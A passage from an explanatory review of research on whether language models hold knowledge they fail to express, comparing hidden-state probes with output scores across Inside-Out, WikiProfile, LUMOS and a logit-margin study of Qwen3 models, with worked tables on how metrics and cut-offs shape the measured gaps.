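The lists may also contain replies that aren't answers, because the prompt for Llama and Mistral told them to write "None" if they could not answer. Under the judge's instructions for marriage questions, any reply that doesn't name a person is incorrect, so "None" can count as a wrong candidate. If a model is likely to write "None", that one reply is enough to reduce K* for answer probability to 0, though it hardly affects K on a long list.

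### Questions left out and wordings left untried

Gekhman and colleagues discarded the roughly 8% of questions whose sampled answers were all right, because there were no wrong answers to compare them with. They mention that they could have set K to 1 for these questions instead, which would have made the gap smaller. For example, if the probe averages 0.70 and the best external score averages 0.50 on the other 92%, including the discarded questions raises the averages to 0.72 and 0.54 and lowers the relative gap from 40% to 34%. The published gap therefore applies to questions that the model sometimes gets wrong, and overstates the gap for the whole set.

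The definition averages K over all ways of asking a question, but the study used one wording per question to save computation. This should make K less precise without necessarily favouring the probe or the external scores. It probably inflates K* for both, because a perfect ranking is easier to achieve under one wording than under several. The gap in K* could grow or shrink as a result.

The never-sampled cases depend more on wording. Elazar and colleagues found that BERT-large gets many more facts right when a correct answer to any one of several wordings is enough. A model that never names the right author when asked "Who is the author of" a book might do so when asked who wrote it. More wordings can only add right answers to the samples, so they would lower the share of questions with no right answer.

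### What a 40% gap can mean

Relative gaps are hard to compare because the same percentage can describe very different improvements:

| External K | Internal K | Absolute gap | Relative gap (%) | Share of the external score's errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 40 | 93 |

In the first row, both scores rank most pairs in the wrong order. In the second row, the external score is no better than chance and the internal score is moderately good. In the last row, the internal score is almost perfect.

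The external score also limits how large the relative gap can be. K can't exceed 1, so a gap of 57% is possible only if the external K is below about 0.64. A model with an external K of 0.90 can't have a gap above about 11%, even with perfect internal knowledge. Large relative gaps will therefore tend to occur where external scores are low. This is another reason to be cautious when comparing Gemma with Llama, and it makes the absolute values of K more informative than the 40% figure.

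### Labels for one side only

Only the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions, so some of its lead may come from learning how to use the model's signals rather than from information missing from the outputs.

Gekhman and colleagues tested one version of this concern. They trained classifiers on the same labels but gave them only the text of the question and answer, represented either by word counts or by an average of the vectors that Qwen3-32B assigns to the tokens. The test set had one right and one wrong answer per question, so guessing would score 50%. The text-only classifiers scored 96% to nearly 100% on the training set but between 49.1% and 50.9% on the test set, where the probe scored 64.0%.

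This is good evidence that the probe didn't learn the test answers from its training questions. It also makes it unlikely that the probe relied on simple clues in the text, such as answers from the key having a neater form than the model's own. But it doesn't show that the probe needs hidden states, since none of these classifiers had access to the model's output probabilities.

Two other details of the study suggest that a score based only on output probabilities might come much closer to the probe's. In early experiments, the researchers also trained a probe on hidden states from the prompt used for P(True), and it performed about as well as their usual one. Both scores then come from the model processing the same text, but P(True) uses only the logit margin, while training selects the layer and weighted sum that work best for the probe. Some of the gap may come from this selection.

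The probe's K rises through the early layers, levels off from about layer 11 or 12 of 32, and drops only slightly at the end. The full list of logits is about as useful to a linear classifier as the last layer's state, so a classifier trained on the logits that follow a candidate answer should reach a K close to the probe's. Because the logits determine the token probabilities, this classifier would count as external under a literal reading of the definition, and most of the measured hidden knowledge could disappear.

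That conclusion is an inference from the layer scores, as *Inside-Out* doesn't include the experiment. The experiment would also stretch the meaning of "expressed", because the classifier could use the probabilities of many thousands of tokens unrelated to the question. A classifier trained on the same questions but limited to the three external scores would be a fairer test. If it matched the probe, the gap would be a result of training. If the probe still scored clearly higher, the case for hidden knowledge would be much stronger.

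### Later studies that train both sides

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) ran a similar comparison on models that pass their hidden states through the same layers several times. Two classifiers predicted whether the model's answer was right, one from log-probabilities and features of the question, and the other from hidden states. Their AUCs were almost equal, at 0.681 and 0.683. Combining the inputs raised the AUC to 0.734, but the 95% interval for the improvement over the first classifier ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so there may be no improvement.

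Hidden states did much better when the classifiers could read only the first 48 tokens of a response, before most responses had stated an answer. Log-probabilities alone gave an AUC of 0.515, close to chance, and adding hidden states raised it by 0.243. A trained external score can therefore match a probe at one point in a response and fail at another. The first result also pools answers to different questions, so it doesn't show how the two would compare on K.

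Villuri and colleagues found that when models write their own answers, a classifier using ten visible features of the answer text can match or beat probes on hidden states. This seems to conflict with *Inside-Out*, where text-only classifiers scored at chance. The different test sets are a likely reason. In *Inside-Out*, every test question has one right and one wrong answer, so spotting easy questions can't help a classifier.

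*Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the external measure of knowledge without training a classifier. It examines the probabilities behind wrong and "unsure" answers and finds that the right answer is often among the most probable candidates. Its measure, Hits@k, counts these cases, so some of the knowledge that a written answer fails to show is visible in the output probabilities.

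Another control keeps the labels but takes the hidden states from a different model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of another model of similar size. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. On factual questions, another model's states worked about as well as the model's own for two of the three. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of these questions, so a probe could do well by detecting that a question was easy for most models.

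A model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% on the factual questions where two models differed, in every model and dataset tested, but no advantage on maths problems. So a model's hidden states seem to carry some information about its own memory, but much less than the probe's overall score suggests. Ashuach and colleagues read the hidden state at the end of the question, before any answer, so their probes could not rank two answers to the same question. Applying their control to the *Inside-Out* lists would mean training a probe on Llama's hidden states to rank Gemma's candidates. If that probe did as well as one trained on Gemma's own states, it would be hard to attribute the knowledge to Gemma.

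## WikiProfile: stored facts and recalled facts without looking inside

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a Google Research study first released in February 2026, tries to separate storage from recall using only the text a model writes rather than its hidden states. A wrong answer may mean that the model never stored the fact (an empty shelf) or that it stored the fact but can't recall it (a lost key). The researchers built a benchmark called WikiProfile to tell the two cases apart and ran it on 13 models.

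### Two tests of storage, four of recall

The study counts a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in a context like the one where it probably appeared in the training text. The facts come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in that text. For example, one fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again.

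Two tasks test whether a model has encoded this fact. In one, the model reads the Wikipedia passage up to just before Paterson's name and has to continue it. In the other, a question about the bassist's name replaces the unfinished last sentence. The researchers added this second version because models tuned for chat may continue a passage sensibly without stating the fact.

Four more questions, asked without the passage, test whether the model knows the fact. Two direct questions ask for the bassist, and two reverse questions name the bassist and ask for the band. One question in each pair follows Wikipedia's wording closely, and the other sounds more like something a person would ask.

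The model answers every question eight times at a temperature of 1, and a grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect, partly correct or other. The grade for a question *q* is the share of correct answers (*c*) among those marked correct or incorrect (*i*):

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

A grade above 0.5 is a pass. The grade excludes replies such as "I don't know", so a model that gives seven of them and one right answer gets a perfect grade. The researchers report that under 5% of responses are ungradable in this way.

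If $E_f$ is the set of two encoding tasks for a fact *f*, and $Q_f$ is the set of four questions, then

$$f \text{ is encoded if } \exists\, q \in E_f : g(q) > 0.5, \qquad f \text{ is known if } \forall\, q \in Q_f : g(q) > 0.5$$

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either encoding task, but knowing it requires passing all four questions. The researchers ask the four questions once with thinking (reasoning before the answer) and once without. They always test encoding without thinking, because reasoning could let a model work out a fact it has not stored.

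### Five profiles

The results place each fact in one of five profiles. The last three columns give the percentage of facts in each profile for three of the models.

| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | yes | not required | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
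| Recall failure | yes | no | no | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Encoding failure | no | no | no | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A model could also know a fact without thinking and yet fail both encoding tasks. This happened for at most 0.5% of facts, and the researchers left these cases out as probable noise.

Gemini-3-Pro encodes 98% of the facts and GPT-5 95%, but without thinking they fail to recall roughly a quarter to a third of the facts. The paper gives this range as 25–33% in its introduction and 26–34% in its results, and the profile percentages add up to 25.8% for Gemini-3-Pro and 33.7% for GPT-5. Each model fails to recall about 11–12% of the facts both with and without thinking. The total failure rate with thinking is slightly higher because it also includes some facts that a model recalls only without thinking.

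### From 10,000 pages to 2,150 facts

The researchers started with the opening summaries of 10,000 Wikipedia pages. Gemini-2.5-Pro picked out 33,709 names, dates and other items that could serve as answers. The same model then checked these items and kept 12,031 for which the preceding text pointed to a single answer that was hard to guess and would not change over time. From these, the researchers drew a sample of 5,000, balanced by topic and answer type.

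Gemini-2.5-Pro also wrote the questions. Each fact has ten: the two encoding tasks, the four knowledge questions, and a multiple-choice version of each knowledge question. One bad question was enough to remove a fact. One check dropped 31.5% of the facts that reached it, because the direct and reverse questions didn't match or one of them was too easy. Another used Google Search to find questions with several valid answers.

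Finally, the researchers reviewed 237 facts for which four leading models had all failed the same question, and removed 43. They also checked 50 facts that three of the four models had got wrong, and found errors in 3 of the 50. A single faulty question can make a fact count as unknown, so faulty questions probably caused a few of the remaining recall failures.

### Does recall improve with size?

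*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* concludes that larger models store more facts but don't necessarily get better at recalling them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded falls from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter version to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter version, while the share encoded but not directly recalled rises from about 14% to 40%.

But a model can only have a recall failure on a fact it has encoded, so a model that stores more has more chances to fail. Dividing direct recall by the number of encoded facts gives a different impression:

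| Gemma 3 version | Encoded (% of facts) | Directly recalled (% of facts) | Directly recalled (% of encoded facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 6 |
| 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 24 |
| 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 37 |
| 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 47 |

Within this family, recall improves a great deal with model size. The improvement may be larger than it looks, because the facts that only the bigger models encode are probably harder.

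### One pass out of two, four out of four

The definitions alone create a gap between encoding and knowledge. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others and with or without the Wikipedia passage. It would pass at least one of the two encoding tasks for 99% of facts, but all four knowledge questions for only 66% (0.9 to the fourth power). About a third of the facts would then look stored but inaccessible, even though the passage makes no difference. If encoding instead required passing both tasks and knowledge required only one correct answer, the model would encode 81% of the facts and know 99.99% of them.

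The researchers chose the two rules deliberately, arguing that reproducing a fact once is enough to show that it is stored, while knowledge should hold across different wordings and in both directions. This is a reasonable distinction, but it means the difference between the percentages doesn't measure how much is lost between storage and recall.

A model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others, so real tests are not independent. If the results for each fact always agreed, both rates in the example would be 90%. The study reports how often models pass both direct questions and both reverse questions about the facts they encode, which helps show where real models fall between independence and full agreement. The last column below is direct recall divided by the share of facts encoded.

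| Model | Both direct (%) | Both reverse (%) | All four, if the directions were independent (%) | All four, actual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 86.9 | 81.2 | 70.6 | 73.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 88.9 | 83.0 | 73.8 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5 | 83.0 | 74.0 | 61.4 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.9 | 77.4 | 66.5 | 68.7 |

The actual rates are only about 2 to 3 points higher than they would be if the two directions were independent, so requiring both lowers the score almost as much as adding an unrelated test would.

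Direct questions alone are a fairer comparison with the encoding tasks, because both require the same answer. When only direct questions are counted, Gemini-3-Pro fails to recall 13% of the facts it encodes instead of 26%, and GPT-5 fails to recall 17% instead of 35%. About half of the reported recall gap comes from requiring the model to answer in reverse as well.

To check robustness, the researchers tried five other pass marks, and the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts at 0.99. Different ways of handling partly correct answers had little effect, and a grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the Gemini one on 98.2% of 4,160 responses.

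They also confirmed that eight responses per question give a stable pass rate for any one task, but chance still affects the two definitions in opposite directions. If a model has a 60% chance of giving the right answer each time, whatever the question, it gets at least five of eight right about 59% of the time. Such a model would have an 84% chance of counting as encoding the fact and a 12% chance of counting as knowing it.

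Wording could still be a cause, even though 104 statistical tests found no significant difference in pass rates between questions close to Wikipedia's wording and more natural ones. Two wordings can have the same pass rate but fail on different facts, and this inconsistency counts against a model under the definition of knowledge.

### Rare facts

To see which facts are hard to recall, the researchers compared the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with the most-visited fifth. GPT-5 encodes 90.7% of the facts from the rarely visited pages and 98.4% of those from the popular ones, a gap of under 8 points. Of the facts it encodes, it directly recalls 52.9% from the rarely visited pages and 77.8% from the popular ones, a gap of about 25 points. Thinking narrows the recall gap to 14.5 points. The researchers infer that models have stored most rare facts and that the main difficulty is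 recalling them.

The pass rules exaggerate this contrast too. Suppose a model passes each test about a popular fact 95% of the time and each test about a rare one 85% of the time, again independently. The rules would turn this 10-point difference into a 2-point gap in facts encoded (99.8% versus 97.8%) and a 29-point gap in facts known (81% versus 52%).

Counting failures instead of successes also weakens the claim that storage hardly depends on popularity. GPT-5 fails to encode rare facts almost six times as often as popular ones (9.3% against 1.6%), but it fails to recall them directly only about twice as often (47.1% against 22.2%).

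### Recognising an answer and producing it

A model that has learned "A is B" often fails when asked a question whose answer is A. Researchers call this the reversal curse and have often taken it as a sign that models learn facts in only one direction. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tests this explanation by comparing open questions with multiple-choice ones, where the model only has to recognise the right answer among four options. The figures are for facts that each model encodes, when it answers without thinking.

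| Model | Open, direct (%) | Open, reverse (%) | Multiple choice, direct (%) | Multiple choice, reverse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 88.9 | 83.0 | 96.2 | 96.0 |
| GPT-5 | 83.0 | 74.0 | 86.0 | 90.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.9 | 77.4 | 85.1 | 92.0 |

On open questions, 12 of the 13 models did worse in reverse. On multiple-choice questions, nine models did better in reverse and the other four did about equally well in both directions. The study concludes that models link the two items in both directions but have trouble producing the answer. Consistent with this, thinking cuts GPT-5's disadvantage on reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

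Multiple choice is an imperfect test of this, because a model can also succeed by elimination. In the reverse question about Bobby Paterson, the options are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. According to the question, former members of Friends Again formed the band, so a model can almost rule out Friends Again as the answer.

The answer options can also mislead a model: GPT-4.1 did slightly worse on direct questions when it chose from options that included the right answer than when it had to produce the answer itself. Direct and reverse questions have different wrong options, so some of the difference in results may come from how tempting those options are. The researchers found the same pattern within each type of answer, such as people or places, but this doesn't control for the difficulty of the options.

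### Does the passage give the answer away?

The encoding tasks supply a passage with a median length of 100 words, which might be enough for a model to infer a fact it never stored. The researchers tried to prevent this by having Gemini-2.5-Pro reject any answer that a reader could guess from common sense or from the passage. In their instructions, they list "Iran" as an example of a bad answer because the passage had just given the Strait of Hormuz's Persian name. They list "first modern Olympics" as an acceptable ending to a passage about a stadium in Athens because the location suggests the Olympics but not which Games.

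These filters rely on one model to identify what is guessable. WikiProfile has no control group of passages about events after a model's training ended. Such a group would provide a more direct check, because the model could succeed on it only through inference or luck.

Given the same passages, Gemma-3-1B, a small model, reproduces only 14% of the facts, so most of the answers can't be obvious. But a larger model can infer more from the same clues, so this result doesn't put a limit on how many of GPT-5's successes are guesses.

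The passage may also help without revealing the answer, by mentioning related facts that make the stored one easier to retrieve. "Encoded" would then be the right label, but it would describe what the model can do when given those related facts, which a user who asks only the question doesn't supply.

### Hidden knowledge as a matter of context

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* suggests that this could explain some of the hidden knowledge that other researchers have measured with probes. The model may be able to state a fact that seems available only in its hidden states if the prompt provides the right context. If so, richer prompts should shrink the probe's lead in *Inside-Out*, since that study used one short wording per question.

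The idea is plausible, but WikiProfile can't test it because the benchmark doesn't measure hidden states. The Gemma 3 weights are public, so researchers could train a probe on questions without the passage. They could then take the facts that Gemma fails to recall and compare the probe's results on the facts Gemma encodes with its results on the facts Gemma doesn't encode. If the idea is right, the probe should rank the correct answer first much more often for the encoded facts.

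### Checking what the model was trained on

WikiProfile assumes that its facts were in the training text, because this can't be checked for commercial models. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public, and wrote four-option questions from passages in that data. They compared these "seen" questions with questions about events after March 25, 2025, which they treated as unseen. They also counted how often each person, place or other entity is named in the data, and selected a group of entities named exactly once.

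On questions about these rare entities, the 7-billion-parameter model chose the right answer 53.6% of the time, while a linear probe on its hidden states scored 84.3. Ye and colleagues interpret the difference as knowledge that the model encodes but fails to express. But the two numbers measure different things, because the probe's score is the average probability it gives to correct answers. A probe that gave every answer, right or wrong, a probability of 0.843 would get the same score.

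Another classifier in the study, SAPLMA, allows a better comparison with the model because both have to choose one of the four options. SAPLMA was right 75.7% of the time, which reduces the gap from 31 points to 22. Showing the model five example questions with answers raised its accuracy to 63.3% and narrowed the gap to 12 points. Even this comparison favours SAPLMA, because it always picks its top-scoring option, while the model's accuracy is an average over 11 answers, ten of them sampled at a temperature of 1.

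The unseen questions show a bigger problem. The next table uses results from the study's appendix to compare seen facts from the web with later events described on Wikipedia.

| OLMo 2 version | Seen: model (%) | Seen: SAPLMA (%) | Gap (points) | Later events: model (%) | Later events: SAPLMA (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 70.1 | 83.2 | 13 | 47.5 | 67.1 | 20 |
| 13B | 74.3 | 84.4 | 10 | 52.6 | 74.8 | 22 |
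| 32B | 80.2 | 86.2 | 6 | 60.5 | 75.0 | 14 |

At every size, the classifier's lead over the model is larger for the later events than for the facts in the training data. The lead on later events can't come from stored facts about them, because they had not happened when the model was trained. It may come from clues in how the options were written, or from older knowledge that makes one option more plausible. On another set of unseen questions, from the news dataset RealTime QA, the lead was 13, 11 and 4 points, about the same as for seen facts. A classifier's lead over a model's answers is therefore not enough to show that the model has stored something it fails to express.

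For their main analysis, Ye and colleagues removed every unseen question that any of the three models had answered correctly at least once in 11 attempts without answer options. This makes older knowledge less likely to help, but they acknowledge that it also selects questions the models find hard. The filtering lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on later events from 60.5% to 43.8%.

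Both figures are well above the 25% expected from guessing, so picking the right option is weak evidence that a model has stored a fact. This also applies to WikiProfile's multiple-choice results.

Researchers can't tell what a model has stored from its training data alone either. Ye and colleagues counted exact matches of names, which can miss a fact stated in other words, and a model can be trained on a fact without storing it. Researchers could combine the two methods by giving OLMo 2 the opening of Wikipedia articles about events after its training and counting how often it completes them correctly. That rate would show how much of what WikiProfile calls encoding is inference from the passage.

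## A verification experiment: comparing the probe with the model's own output scores

A classifier can also beat a model's answers simply because the model favours one answer whatever the question. Villuri and colleagues studied an extreme case, in which they asked Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, whether each of 1,200 logical conclusions was valid. Half were invalid, but the model answered YES every time and so scored 50%. A linear probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. Most of this apparent hidden knowledge was visible in the model's output scores.

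### The task

The conclusions come from 30 proof structures, each written out in 20 subject areas. The prompt lists the premises of a proof and a candidate conclusion, and the model must answer with one word, YES or NO. Each of the 600 proofs appears once with its true conclusion and once with a false one that differs by a single change of meaning. In 527 of the false conclusions, a positive statement becomes negative or the reverse. A few others swap two parts of a sentence, so that "the application builds and the module is tested" becomes "the module builds and the application is tested".

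This design avoids two problems with factual questions. The correct answers follow from logic, so nobody has to grade the answers. Each answer is also one word from a fixed pair, so spelling and length matter much less.

The model also answered YES to 503 more false conclusions that a program had written using fixed rules. Reversing the order of the options changed nothing. When the researchers negated the question, YES became the correct answer for false conclusions and NO for true ones. The model then answered NO 40 times, but 32 of those answers were for false conclusions and therefore wrong.

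The probe was trained on 29 proof structures and tested on the thirtieth, and this was repeated until each structure had served as the test. Its AUC was at least 0.90 on every structure. Methods that used only the text did much worse. Word overlap between the conclusion and the premises gave an AUC of 0.759, and a classifier on vectors from a separate text encoder gave 0.642.

### The logit margin

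The logit margin is the difference between the logits for YES and NO:

$$m = z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}} = (u_{\text{YES}} - u_{\text{NO}}) \cdot h$$

Here *h* is the final hidden state, and each *u* is the row of the output matrix that produces one token's logit. If the model must choose between the two words, it answers YES whenever *m* is above zero. Like a linear probe's score, the margin is a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, but its weights are already part of the model.

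The margin between the model's two output scores, which required no training, ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887. The probe's AUC was 0.076 higher, with a 95% interval from 0.057 to 0.096. Most of the information the probe could find was therefore already in the two scores that produced the written answers, even though the answers themselves contained none.

### An offset of 4.6 standard deviations

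In this invented example, the model ranks the conclusions well but still answers YES to all of them. The fourth column gives the verdicts at the model's own cut-off of zero, and the last column gives them at a cut-off of 2.9.

| Conclusion | Margin | Probability of YES (against NO) | Cut-off at 0 | Cut-off at 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid 1 | 4.0 | 0.98 | YES, right | YES, right |
| Valid 2 | 3.5 | 0.97 | YES, right | YES, right |
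| Valid 3 | 3.2 | 0.96 | YES, right | YES, right |
| Invalid 1 | 3.0 | 0.95 | YES, wrong | YES, wrong |
| Valid 4 | 2.8 | 0.94 | YES, right | NO, wrong |
| Invalid 2 | 2.5 | 0.92 | YES, wrong | NO, right |
| Invalid 3 | 2.3 | 0.91 | YES, wrong | NO, right |
| Invalid 4 | 1.9 | 0.87 | YES, wrong | NO, right |

The valid conclusion has the higher margin in 15 of the 16 possible pairs, an AUC of 0.94. But the model gives YES a probability of at least 0.87 for every conclusion, so greedy decoding answers YES all eight times and is right four times. The margins average 2.9 with a standard deviation of 0.63, so their average is 4.6 standard deviations above the cut-off of zero. This is the offset Villuri and colleagues measured in Qwen3-0.6B. Moving the cut-off to 2.9 raises the number of correct verdicts from four to six, and moving it to 3.1 would raise it to seven. The AUC stays the same because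 moving the cut-off doesn't change the order of the margins.

On the real data, the researchers chose the cut-off from 29 structures and applied it to the thirtieth. The cut-off was about 2.93 each time and raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%. This is roughly the highest accuracy the margin's ranking allows. If the margins of valid and invalid conclusions follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.887 corresponds to a best possible accuracy of about 80%.

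### What one number can repair

The correction applies a single number to all 1,200 conclusions, which cannot encode the verdict on each one, so it is elicitation rather than teaching. It also works without labelled examples. Setting the cut-off at the median margin, which uses only the fact that half the conclusions are valid, gave the same 81.0%. Finding the median requires a batch of similar questions, so this method would not work for a single question.

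The cut-off also depends on the prompt. A cut-off taken from one phrasing of the question gave 77–83% accuracy on another phrasing with a similar offset, and 63–75% when the offsets differed by about two standard deviations. Estimating the bias from prompts with meaningless placeholders, which works for some other tasks, gave only 55.9% accuracy.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as the correction. The examples moved the margins towards zero, reducing the offset from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01, but barely improved the ranking (AUC rose from 0.880 to 0.893 on the 1,120 conclusions used for this test). Accuracy rose to 81.9%. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any cut-off on the original margins could achieve, so the extra text probably added useful computation.

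### Three diagnoses

When a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe to distinguish three causes.

| Diagnosis | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | High | High | The model ranks well but its cut-off is in the wrong place; one number repairs it |
| Misaligned readout | About 0.5 | High | The information is in the hidden states but the margin misses it; a new cut-off doesn't help |
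| Absence | Low | Low | A linear probe finds nothing more to recover |

Only a misaligned readout fits the usual idea of knowledge hidden inside a model.

Real models can combine these causes. Qwen3-0.6B is mainly miscalibrated, but the probe's lead of 0.076 shows that the model's readout is also slightly misaligned. The researchers also measured this misalignment by comparing how far apart the average valid and invalid conclusions lie along each direction, in units of the spread within each group. The distance was 1.72 along the direction the margin uses and 2.28 along the probe's direction, so the model's own direction achieves about 75% of the separation that the probe's does.

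### Larger models

The cut-off problem disappeared in larger models of the same family, and the probe's lead nearly did.

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of freely written answers (%) | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
| Accuracy when restricted to YES or NO (%) | 50.0 | 92.3 | 94.3 |
| Accuracy with a corrected cut-off (%) | 81.0 | 92.7 | 94.2 |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
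| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead (95% interval) | 0.076 (0.057–0.096) | 0.010 (0.001–0.019) | 0.008 (0.000–0.019) |

The 8B model's freely written answers are less accurate than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 replies contain neither YES nor NO. A researcher who compared the probe only with written answers would conclude that the 8B model has more hidden knowledge than the 4B model, when it is only worse at following the format.

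The probe's lead is only 0.01, but there was little room for a larger one. The 4B model's margin puts 2.1% of pairs in the wrong order, and the probe puts about half as many (1.1%) in the wrong order. The probe's practical value is still small. It correctly judged 52 (63.4%) of the 82 conclusions that the 4B model got wrong, but its overall accuracy of 95.0% implies that it also misjudged about 30 that the model got right.

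The offset doesn't seem to come from the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The base version of the 0.6B model already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations, and the base version of the 4B model had almost none.

### Ninety prompts

To see what moves the cut-off, Villuri and colleagues tested five models from three families with three phrasings of the question, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options. In the 90 of these 120 combinations where the labels were meaningful words, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93). Beyond an offset of about two standard deviations, accuracy was at chance however good the ranking was. The margin's AUC varied much less than accuracy. After correction, the spread in the 4B model's accuracy across prompts shrank from 10.7 points to 2.2. Much of the apparent change in ability from rewording a prompt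 was therefore a change in the cut-off.

The other 30 combinations used arbitrary symbols, such as "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that doesn't. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, so it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round, which no choice of cut-off can correct. The model apparently distinguished the conclusions almost perfectly but matched the symbols to the wrong verdicts, a failure that the three diagnoses don't cover.

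Models often favour one answer on other tasks too. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on yes-or-no questions about words such as "probably" and "might". Each model's score was the lower of its accuracy on questions where Yes was right and its accuracy on questions where No was right. Only nine models beat chance. Some favoured Yes and others No. The study scored answers rather than margins, so the other models may still have ranked the inferences well.

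### Missing premises and mazes

A probe could separate true from false conclusions without any logic if the false ones sound less plausible. The researchers checked this by removing the premises from the input and training a new probe. The AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.817, and to 0.828 when they used premises from a different proof. Most of the probe's success on the logic task therefore didn't require the premises. For negated sentences, the probe reached an AUC of 0.933 from the conclusion alone. The exception was false conclusions that swapped the roles of two things, such as who did what to whom. For these, the AUC was 0.592 without premises and 0.915 with them.

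The maze task removes such clues. The prompt describes an ant's moves on a grid, and the candidate answer gives its final position. Every false position is the true endpoint of another path of the same length, so the position alone doesn't indicate whether the answer is true. A probe given only the candidate answer scored exactly 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES to every candidate.

| Task | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe |
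|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Maze, 2–3 moves | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| Maze, 4–6 moves | 0.538 | 0.581 |

The probe found almost nothing on the longer paths, which suggests that the method doesn't create hidden knowledge where none exists. The results on the shorter paths count against the claim that most hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. The margin was 0.087 above chance and the probe was 0.204 above, so the margin captured less than half of the probe's advantage, compared with over 80% on the logic task. Without plausibility clues, a misaligned readout matters more than the cut-off. However, the model could do only part of the task, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model did better. Its margin had an AUC of 0.799, and a new cut-off raised its accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

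### When the model writes its own conclusions

Villuri and colleagues chose this design after trying the more usual one, in which the model writes an answer and a probe predicts whether it is right. They compared the probes with a classifier that used ten visible features of the text, such as its length, format and completeness. With correctness labels from keyword matching, the classifier had an AUC of 0.870 on new material and the probes 0.856. With stricter labels from two large language models, the classifier scored 0.947 and the probes 0.818 for the 4B model. The small models usually failed by writing fragments, so anyone could spot the errors without understanding the logic.

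The choice of labels also mattered. Keyword matching accepted 15.7% of the answers, but the stricter judges accepted only 5.5%. Because keyword matching depends partly on how an answer looks, a probe that detects the answer's appearance can seem to detect its correctness.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) similarly found that response length alone often detects false answers as well as or better than more complex methods. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, also combined many signals from the prompt, the text, the token probabilities and repeated samples, then measured how much hidden states added. For two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, hidden states raised AUC by at most about 0.004 when the model had to recall identifiers from cybersecurity catalogues. On multiple-choice questions, the gain was 0.039 for the 8B model against the fullest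 set of output signals. The recall test left little room for improvement, since for one model the identifier alone predicted the label with an AUC of 0.98.

Probes sometimes outperform readable features. On the task of checking models' written reasoning, *Certified by Abstention* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.75 for probes and 0.65 for readable features across seven models. A score built from 119 such features to imitate the probe reached only 0.63, so the probes were probably using information that the features missed.

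### Ranking and cut-offs

The results for Qwen3-0.6B can produce four very different gaps from the same 1,200 conclusions.

| Comparison | Probe | Output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC against accuracy of answers | 0.964 | 0.500 | 0.464 |
| Accuracy against accuracy of answers | 89.8% | 50.0% | 39.8 points |
| Accuracy against accuracy, with a fitted cut-off for the margin | 89.8% | 81.0% | 8.8 points |
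| AUC against AUC | 0.964 | 0.887 | 0.076 |

The top row compares an AUC with an accuracy, but AUC measures only ranking, while accuracy also depends on the cut-off. Comparing two accuracies would still be unfair, because training gives the probe a suitable cut-off that the model's answers lack. Researchers can make the comparison fair by fitting a cut-off for both, or by comparing AUCs, which don't depend on a cut-off.

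This may explain part of the large gap that Liu and colleagues found on CREAK, where the outputs scored at about chance level. They judged each assertion with a fixed cut-off between "true" and "false", so a strong preference for one word could have hidden a reasonable ranking of the assertions. The gap was much smaller on SciQ, where the model compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question. But BoolQ also used a fixed cut-off and had almost no gap, so a fixed cut-off doesn't always produce a large one. Liu and colleagues attributed much of the probes' advantage to better calibration on uncertain answers. Except on CREAK, they found few cases where the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong.

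### What this means for the *Inside-Out* gap

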